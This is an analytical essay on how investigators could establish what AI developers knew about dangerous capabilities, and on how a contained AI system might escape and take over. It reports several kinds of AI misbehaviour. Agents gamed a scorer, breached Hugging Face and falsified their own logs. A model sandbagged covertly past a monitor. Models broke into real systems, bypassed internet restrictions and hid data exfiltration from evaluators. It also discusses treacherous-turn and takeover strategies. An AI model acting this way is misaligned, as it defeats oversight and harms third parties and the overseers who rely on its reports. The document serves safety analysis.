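OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its conclusion the night before publication, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests. The wording "cannot rule out" is compatible with a 5% chance and with a 60% chance, so it expresses only suspicion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, is only slightly firmer. An investigator would have to conclude that OpenAI suspected what Astra could do if it had escaped on 20 August, and that OpenAI knew if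 it had escaped on 2 September.

Some journalists lost this distinction within days. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* kept to the company's wording, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. But Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* opens by claiming that OpenAI had assessed Astra's abilities as "critical", and gives the weaker wording further down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) appeared on 19 August, thirteen days before OpenAI announced that a model had reached the threshold. An investigator who relied on press coverage would date OpenAI's knowledge several weeks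 too early.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains the formal finding and some of the grounds for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI doubted this score because Astra's training data might have included the flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Astra failed to exploit the flaw in one task but remembered a different flaw and used it to break in. OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

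OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real targets and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

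The outside evidence is less clear. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results are in some tension with a threshold that requires success against "many" hardened systems, although OpenAI's own experts did see successes. A reader could reasonably think Astra was a borderline case. OpenAI had good grounds for its finding and accepted them. That is enough for knowledge if the finding is correct, but the grounds fall short of proof.

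John Strand, who owns a security firm, was among the critics of the August announcement. He told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had shown they could not be trusted to police themselves. His objection is weaker against a Critical finding, which obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and delay a product. That finding was partly an admission against the company's interest, although it also advertised how powerful the product was. A finding that a model is below a threshold imposes no such burden on the company and deserves more suspicion.

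The rules also give a company a reason not to go beyond suspicion. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical finding requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but "cannot rule out" does not automatically trigger a halt. OpenAI did act on its suspicion by moving Astra's development into isolated environments, encrypting the model, monitoring all its work as an agent and pausing activities that did not meet the new standards. These measures are evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the matter in August, but not that it knew, because it ordered them before the finding.

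If OpenAI had to pause some activities on 7 August because they did not meet the new standards, then people had been using Astra under weaker controls until then. The model presumably already had most of its hacking ability, since testing does not create an ability. The published documents don't show how long this lasted. This period corresponds to the year in story B when the system was already superintelligent but its keepers did not yet know.

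Anyone reconstructing such a record also has to check for later changes to it. OpenAI revised the system card three times in September. For example, it corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in the set-up, and removed a chart from a section on how the model reasons about its graders. Keeping a log of changes is good practice, and none of those in the card's log concerns the cyber finding. But an investigator who wanted to know what OpenAI had told people on 3 September would need a copy saved that day.

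According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model under its third level of protection, which it had designed for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule the ability out, as it had for earlier models. The card would prove that Anthropic suspected the ability and acted on the suspicion, but not that it knew the model had the ability.

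### A comparable record for superintelligence

The Astra record concerns one ability, and the same system card contains evidence that Astra was far from superintelligent. In one test, Astra and 19 scientists with doctorates had to work out what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. A scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%. Astra scored 41%, or 45% if its refusals count as correct. A system that does worse than good specialists at ordinary laboratory troubleshooting doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, even if it can break into almost any computer.

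To match the Astra record, a developer would first need a written threshold for superintelligence, adopted before the tests. The Critical threshold had the same wording in September 2026 as in April 2025, so OpenAI could not have adjusted it to fit Astra's results. The *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for superintelligence. The closest it has is the Critical level for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A system could therefore qualify by being superhuman in a single profession. OpenAI found that Astra did not reach even the lower level, High, in this category.

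The tests would have to cover nearly every domain and compare the system with the best people in each. Most of OpenAI's thresholds do not make this comparison because they are meant to measure danger. Skilled human teams also find unknown flaws in well-defended software, so a model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity without surpassing them. A record for superintelligence would have to include the developer's conclusions about domains, such as persuasion, that it could not safely test.

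Any proof would also have to account for the possibility that the system was hiding its ability. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably. Astra did this on request, and there is no evidence that it did so in the tests behind the findings. But a document from 2034 in which the keepers found their system to be merely human-level would prove little about the system, though it would be good evidence of what the keepers believed.

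Finally, the record would have to show who accepted the finding, and when. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The system card states that the leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so the leaders must have accepted the Critical finding by 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the finding to the public that day. The published documents date the leadership's acceptance only to between 18 August and 1 September.

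OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for intelligence in general. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, which would produce dated records of roughly the kind needed to prove what they knew. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model, together with other tests.

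Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Developers can measure it with little compute and compare successive models on the same text. But it doesn't show whether a model has reached human level in general. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next word. Those models were far below human level at most other things. Developers could take a sharp drop in perplexity as a warning that a new model was a large step beyond the last one, but they would need other tests to know that it was superintelligent.

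### Duties to create a record

Most of the documents about Astra exist because OpenAI chose to write them and then to release the model. For a system that stays inside a closed facility, an investigator might depend on legally required records, and in 2026 few laws required any for such systems.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including models the public has never heard of. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

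The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Astra went from suspicion to rollout in 27 days, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries. A summary also doesn't have to include the test results, and the law doesn't require companies to say whether they think a system is superintelligent or to have an independent audit. An investigator might find a dated document in a government office that mentions a risk of losing control. That would be useful, but it might not show how good the company's evidence was.

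New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. A quick report would help to date an escape and would leave people less time to adjust their memories. But the duty to report begins only once an incident has happened, so it produces no evidence of what anyone knew beforehand.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies with the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, so the notice can be due before the model is finished. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to ability. The rules also exempt research and development on a model before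 it reaches the market, so a company that never intended to sell its superintelligence could argue that it had very few obligations to the Commission.

The voluntary commitments of September 2026 go further on paper. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 29 September they joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. An evaluator inside the company could see a system years before its release and record what the staff believed about it at the time. Those notes would be most useful if the evaluator kept a copy out of reach of both the company and the system.

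## How a contained system could get out later

The system in story B becomes superintelligent in 2033 but does not escape until 2036. It may have escaped then because it had become more capable or because its keepers had loosened the restrictions, or it may have been able to leave much earlier and waited.

### Why containment might fail after years

The keepers in story B build a box for the system they have, then continue to improve the system. A box that passed its tests in 2033 holds a much more capable system by 2036, even if nobody has changed the box. The keepers could repeat the tests for each new version, but if the tests take six months and a new version arrives every three months, the results will always be for an older system.

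Keepers also loosen restrictions to make the system more useful and to test it. Safeguards that block dangerous requests also hide what the system could do without them, so keepers have to switch some of them off to measure its full ability. Testing whether a system is superintelligent can therefore make it easier for the system to escape.

The number of people involved usually grows during a long confinement. Suppose each person with access to the system has a 1% chance per year of making a serious mistake or deliberately letting it out. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 10% with ten people and 87% with 200. Extra copies of the system add to the risk in a similar way, because each copy may find a weakness the others missed.

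### The treacherous turn

A system might also stay contained because escape is more likely to succeed later. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. He points out that behaving well in a box is useful to a system whatever its goals are, because it makes people more willing to trust it and let it out. Keepers should therefore expect years of good behaviour from a dangerous system as well as from a safe one.

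Waiting is risky for the system because its keepers might replace it or switch it off in the meantime. Suppose an escape attempt would have a 20% chance of success in 2034 and a 90% chance in 2036. If the system has a 70% chance of still being in use in 2036, waiting gives it a 63% chance of getting out (0.7 × 0.9), about three times its chance in 2034. If its chance of lasting until 2036 were below 22%, it would do better to try in 2034, despite the 80% chance of failure.

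Keepers who often replace their systems might provoke early escape attempts, most of which would fail and warn them. This doesn't work if the system expects its successor to have the same goals, because it then loses little by being replaced.

The turn need not involve deceit beforehand. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to be helpful. Once it is powerful enough, it can do better by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Keepers who searched the system's earlier reasoning for a hidden plan would not find one, because it had no such plan until it gained the new option.

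A system that plans to deceive its keepers has to be good at hiding its intentions before it first acts on them. If systems get better at deception gradually, the keepers may catch clumsy attempts by earlier versions and so have some warning. They would still have to treat those attempts as a sign of what a more skilled version might do, not just as faults to correct.

### Escape, theft and release

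People can also take a system out of its box. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy, a criminal or an angry employee could copy it. The thieves may have a weaker box or none, but the system escapes only if it later gets out of their control. If the system persuaded the employee to copy the files and then got out of everyone's control, it escaped with human help.

The people in charge of the system might instead decide to let it out. A company could offer it for sale, or a government could order the company to connect it to a military network. This would be a release, because the people in charge permitted it, but it could still be disastrous. An investigator would look for failures in the restrictions on the system after an escape, in the security against thieves after a theft, and in the judgement of whoever approved it after a release.

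### A simple model of the risk

A simple model shows how a small yearly risk adds up. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the escape rate of a superintelligence. Suppose a system has the same chance of escaping at every moment, at a rate of r per year. The chance that it gets out within t years is

chance of escape = 1 − e^(−rt)

The formula comes from dividing each year into n short periods, each with an r/n chance of escape. The probability that the system stays contained for t years is then (1 − r/n)^(nt), which approaches e^(−rt) as the periods get shorter.

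At a constant rate of 5% a year, the chance that a system escapes is 14% in three years and 39% in ten. For ten independent systems, the combined rate is ten times as high, and the chance that at least one escapes within ten years is over 99%. If the rate is instead 5% in the first year and halves every year after that, the rates for all future years add up to 10%, so the chance that a given system ever escapes is about 10%.

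| Escape rate | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year, one system | 14% | 39% | Certain |
| 5% a year, ten independent systems | 78% | over 99% | Certain |
| 5% at first, halving every year, one system | 8% | about 10% | about 10% |
| 5% at first, halving every year, ten independent systems | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| 5% at first, doubling every year, one system | 30% | over 99% | Certain |

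In November 2026, Stuart Russell asked how people could retain power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In this model, any constant escape rate, however small, makes escape certain eventually. Keeping a system contained forever requires the rate to fall fast enough that its total over all future years is small.

Which curve applies depends mainly on whether the keepers find and repair weaknesses faster than the system gets better at exploiting them. On the halving curve, the rate has to fall to about one in 10,000 by the tenth year and keep falling. The keepers might manage this for a while if they stopped improving the system and kept working on the box. If they did the reverse, or granted every request for wider access, the rate would rise.

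The average escape rate can also fall even if nobody repairs anything. Suppose half of all boxes are perfect and the other half have an escape rate of 10% a year. The average rate is 5% at first. After ten years, most of the faulty boxes have failed, so the average among the remaining boxes is 2.7%, although each remaining faulty box still has a rate of 10%.

The model is a poor fit for a system that waits for its chance. Such a system has an escape rate near zero for years, then one day is almost certain to leave, and no calculation based on those years would predict that day. The model also assumes that the ten systems are independent, but ten copies in boxes of the same design share the same weaknesses. If one flaw would free all of them at once, the chance of an escape in ten years could be nearer 39% than 99%. Copies that can communicate pose a different problem, as AI agents showed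 in July 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That month OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on a problem with software tools. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they gained access to both. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

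The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a group of research computers.

They did this to pass a test. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that were stuck looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. Most had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Because it didn't, the attack could not have improved their scores.

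OpenAI traces the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, during earlier training runs. One of its teams saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their repairs accidentally erased the board, and by 8 July agents had built another. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, eight days after agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In both invented stories, the takeover comes within a week of the escape, so an alert on the eighth day would have been too late.

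OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the model that was mainly responsible and delayed its larger training runs. By then most of the activity at Hugging Face was already over. Wijk and colleagues say this was partly because the agents had not found what they were looking for, and partly because many of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, had simply ended.

The agents did not act independently. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to try experiments for the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined in, although others recognized it as unethical and refused. Once one agent had found a way into a system, hundreds could use it within hours. Multiplying one agent's escape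 rate by the number of agents would therefore probably underestimate the escape rate of a group that shares its discoveries.

At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. Whenever the investigators could read an agent's reasons, it was trying to deceive the scoring program, not people. But keepers use the same records to find out what a system has done, so the agents were working on an ability that a treacherous system would need. Their behavior was not itself a treacherous turn, since nothing suggests that they had been biding their time or wanted power for its own sake.

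### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during six of these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet.

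Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

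The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July. Only the research model had stopped its attack because the target was real. The software library's own security system removed the malicious program.

In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious as these four.

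Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. For the later assessment, it restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

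These tests give a little evidence about how the risk changes between models. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Bostrom's argument gives another reason for caution, because a model that had become better at recognizing tests would also misbehave in fewer of them.

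Even a very low rate produces incidents if there are enough runs. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent and equally risky, a company would have an even chance of at least one break-in after about 16,000 runs. But four of the six were attempts at the same test, so the risk was concentrated in a few badly configured tests. Finding and fixing those tests would have reduced the risk more than making every run slightly safer.

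### The September case

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify a person from a few biographical clues. It was allowed to search a stored copy of the web but not the live internet. When its searches failed, it got around the restriction and sent questions to another company's public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It first tried a question about the capital of France, and when that worked, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the model asked how to get wider access to the web.

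OpenAI noticed this case much sooner than it noticed the July attack, but was slow to act on it. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools.

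OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The restriction failed, and although monitoring detected this, it did not lead to a prompt shutdown. The company also reported that its training had already correctly penalised this kind of behaviour. The penalties evidently did not prevent it, so they could not replace the restriction.

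Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found access keys for government education data but gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident of its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

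In October OpenAI's public list reached 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată*, a Romanian report that draws on Fortune. OpenAI had discovered three of the four newest only in August or September. In one of the four, a model meant to look for public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. It kept its access after its changes to the system were undone, and did not tell the evaluators what it had done.

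| What happened | When it began | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August |
| The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 23–24 July |
| A GPT-5.6 Sol model pays for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July |
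| OpenAI's model questions an outside chatbot | 20 September | During the run |

Because of the long delays, incident counts for recent months are probably too low. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. The increase is small and could come from wider use of agents or from people looking harder after the attack on Hugging Face. But the figures suggest that the total was not falling, even if each new model misbehaves less often than the last.

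### Weak set-ups and strong boxes

Nobody has shown that any of these models was superintelligent, and no takeover followed. A system can therefore get past its restrictions without being a superintelligence and without a hard takeoff. The incidents did not go as far as the escape in story B. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to leave its test, and OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they were doing. The July attack came closest, because OpenAI could not call back agents it did not know were loose.

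It is reasonable to reply that these incidents involved faulty tests, not strong containment. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* argues that the attack was a failure of safeguards in a lightly protected research set-up, not a sign that AI agents are about to take over everything. The details largely support this. Anthropic's models were not contained, since they had an open internet connection. OpenAI found that, in these tests, the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the computers it runs on. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the incidents shows that a system could get out of a computer with no network hardware.

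But the developers had believed that their restrictions worked. OpenAI had tested and validated the agents' virtual computers, which still had flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic and the company that built its tests wrongly thought the models were offline. OpenAI strengthened its isolation after July, but a model got past the new restrictions in September. The people containing a superintelligence could make the same kind of mistake about much stronger restrictions, which would have to hold a much more capable system.

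Researchers told Axios that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents in July were easy to identify afterwards because they had left tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing, but a system capable of a treacherous turn would have good reason not to leave any.

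## How fast takeover could follow escape

A system that escapes does not necessarily take over. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, from a "strict" one, which is permanent, and puts only the strict kind in its most severe class. How quickly an escape becomes a takeover depends on what the system can do when it gets out, what resources it has and how well people defend themselves.

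None of these is the speed of the takeoff. The system in story B took three years to become superintelligent, but it escapes with its abilities complete and could be in power within a week. A system that became superintelligent in three days might escape with no money, few computers and no factories, and need five years to gain power. A quick takeover is therefore little evidence of how long the earlier stages took.

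### Reasons to expect speed

Software can multiply much faster than people can. A model stored in two terabytes of files would cross a connection of ten gigabits a second in under half an hour, and the copy would have all the skills of the original. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI can do expert research at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A system that seized those computers would have this workforce almost at once.

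A contained system can also plan before it escapes, and this planning time doesn't count towards the interval from escape to takeover. The system in story B has three years to plan, equivalent to 90 years of human thinking if it thinks 30 times as fast as people. Some of its plans would be out of date by 2036, and containment would limit what it could learn, but power grids and chains of command change slowly.

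After an escape, many copies of the superintelligence can carry out the takeover plan at once. If the plan requires five separate tasks that take ten days each, one team would need 50 days, but five teams working in parallel would need only ten. Some copies could break into computer systems while others earned money or negotiated with governments, and defenders would have to respond to all of these activities at the same time.

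In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that such numbers could be enough even if no copy were more capable than a person. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running it takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

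The copies would still need somewhere to work where people could not switch them off. Karnofsky suggests they might persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and property for them. They might also stay on a company's servers and pretend to do their jobs. From there they could earn money, recruit more allies and develop weapons. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could use spare computers anywhere to make more copies.

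Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs work together against humanity. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, especially his reply to the objection that rival companies and governments would keep one another's AIs in check. AIs that have all joined the same side would not check one another, but if half of them help people instead, numbers alone no longer favour the attackers.

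### Slow takeoff and decisive advantage

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that one project or AI would get a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff at 30% or more. Many people expect a slow takeoff to prevent this, because rivals would stay close behind and could combine against the leader.

He compared countries by Elo ratings, as if they were chess players. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have led the entire world of 1910 by about 400 points, enough to win about 90% of the time. By this estimate, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it becomes a hundred times as fast, about four months should be. Leads of this size are common in technology. A project could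 protect its lead by using everyone's published discoveries and hiding its own. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 a year, so it is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast, the rivals find 1,000 ideas a year and could find those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas. It is unlikely to have them if most of its progress comes from published discoveries that help its rivals just as much.

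He still thinks that a short lead would be enough and that such leads are common, but he no longer claims that a project could easily keep its lead as progress sped up. He suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still get a decisive advantage. Small groups have often gained control of large ones, so a company already controlled by its own AIs might take over the US government through lobbying and activism, without having to defeat a country in war.

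In story B, a rival one year behind would have its own superintelligence in 2034, two years before the escape. The escaped system might still be ahead, since its keepers went on improving it, but it would face opponents of a similar kind. In story A, a rival three months behind would not have reached human level when the system took power on 10 March. A hard takeoff therefore makes it less likely that anyone has a comparable system to defend with. This is the best reason to associate hard takeoffs with quick takeovers, though it concerns the defenders' weakness, which the speed of a takeover would not directly reveal.

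### Reasons to expect delay

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would run on the computers that trained the system, but an escaped system may have had to leave those computers behind. By his figures, a chip that does 10^15 operations a second could run at most ten copies, so a million copies would need at least 100,000 such chips. If the system starts with 1,000 copies and uses their earnings to rent more computers, the number of copies has to double ten times to reach a million. This takes ten weeks if it doubles every week, and two and a half years if it doubles every three months.

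A takeover may also need technology that does not exist yet. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, thinks the main disagreement about takeoff is how quickly AI could develop such technology. On the fast view she describes, AI first becomes vastly superhuman through software alone, and centuries' worth of new physical technology follows within months, weeks or days. A six-month lead in AI would then probably be decisive. On the slow view, AI has to automate factories as well as research before progress can speed up further progress, so changes in the physical world appear earlier and takeoff takes years. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation all take time.

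An escaped system also depends on the people it is trying to defeat. A RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction concluded, as quoted in The Sociable, that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. To keep running without them, the system would first have to build robots able to maintain power stations and chip factories. But this is a stronger reason to expect delay before extermination than before takeover, because a system that took control could keep people working, as conquerors usually do.

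The longer these preparations take, the more likely somebody is to notice them. A system that expected people to discover it and try to shut it down might act before it was ready, and people who expected an attack would have a similar reason to act first. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too and can still go from calm to open fighting very quickly.

Defenders may also have some lasting advantages. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a dispute over whether AI could disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent this and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But Lukas Gloor, whom the paper also cites, suggests that a system could avoid a direct attack by sending its code to foreign governments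 with little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world.

Chan and colleagues expect defence to be easier in software than in biology. AI could speed up both attacks and repairs on computer networks. It could also speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to make vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Defenders could still lose to a biological attack even if their AI were as good as the attacker's.

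### The fast-takeoff dilemma

In November 2026 Hendrik Luuk, a machine-learning researcher at the drug company Pfizer, published a model of how much intelligence can speed up such a process. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, writes an agent's competence, its ability to affect the world, as

competence = IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Control means the actions the agent can actually carry out with its tools, permissions and physical access. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers known procedures, and the third covers what control can do without much knowledge, as when a mediocre ruler inherits a powerful state.

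The same expression equals C × (1 + K + IK). An agent without control therefore has no competence, and doubling its control doubles its competence. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 while control stays the same increases competence by at most half, even with complete knowledge. By using this formula, Luuk assumes much of what he concludes about the importance of control. He presents it as an accounting device, not a measured law, and he treats the ways an intelligent system might gain knowledge and control separately.

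For this he lists conditions that would together be sufficient for a fast catastrophe, one that takes between minutes and a couple of weeks:

- A superintelligence exists.
- It already has the knowledge it needs, or gets it quickly.
- It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something capable of causing a catastrophe.
- The knowledge and control together make it competent to cause one.
- It quickly uses that competence.

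Luuk mainly disputes that the superintelligence could get the knowledge quickly. If its plan requires new physical technology, it has to run experiments, and thinking faster does not make cultures grow or materials age more quickly.

His simulation represents research as a search through 100 ideas that might improve the agent's position. Some can be tested only after the agent has confirmed others, as an engineer needs a working engine before testing an aeroplane. Most scenarios also add useless ideas. The agent tests one idea at a time. Its intelligence is the chance that it picks the best available idea at each step; otherwise it picks at random. This chance is 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. Both agents take equally long to test an idea.

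If a share r of the available ideas would help, the superintelligent agent finds the next useful one faster by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

This is about 1.7 when half the ideas are useful and about 8.3 when one in a hundred is. It can never exceed 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each and recorded how long the agents took to make all the improvements they could find.

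| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, three useless ideas added for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital research, little initial knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with ten authorisation barriers | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
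| Physical research, little initial knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same, with ten authorisation barriers | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The times are in arbitrary units. A digital test takes one unit and a physical test takes 100. The last four scenarios add nine useless ideas for each real one. The barriers represent steps such as approval by several people. They make a digital test take 20 times as long and a physical test five times as long.

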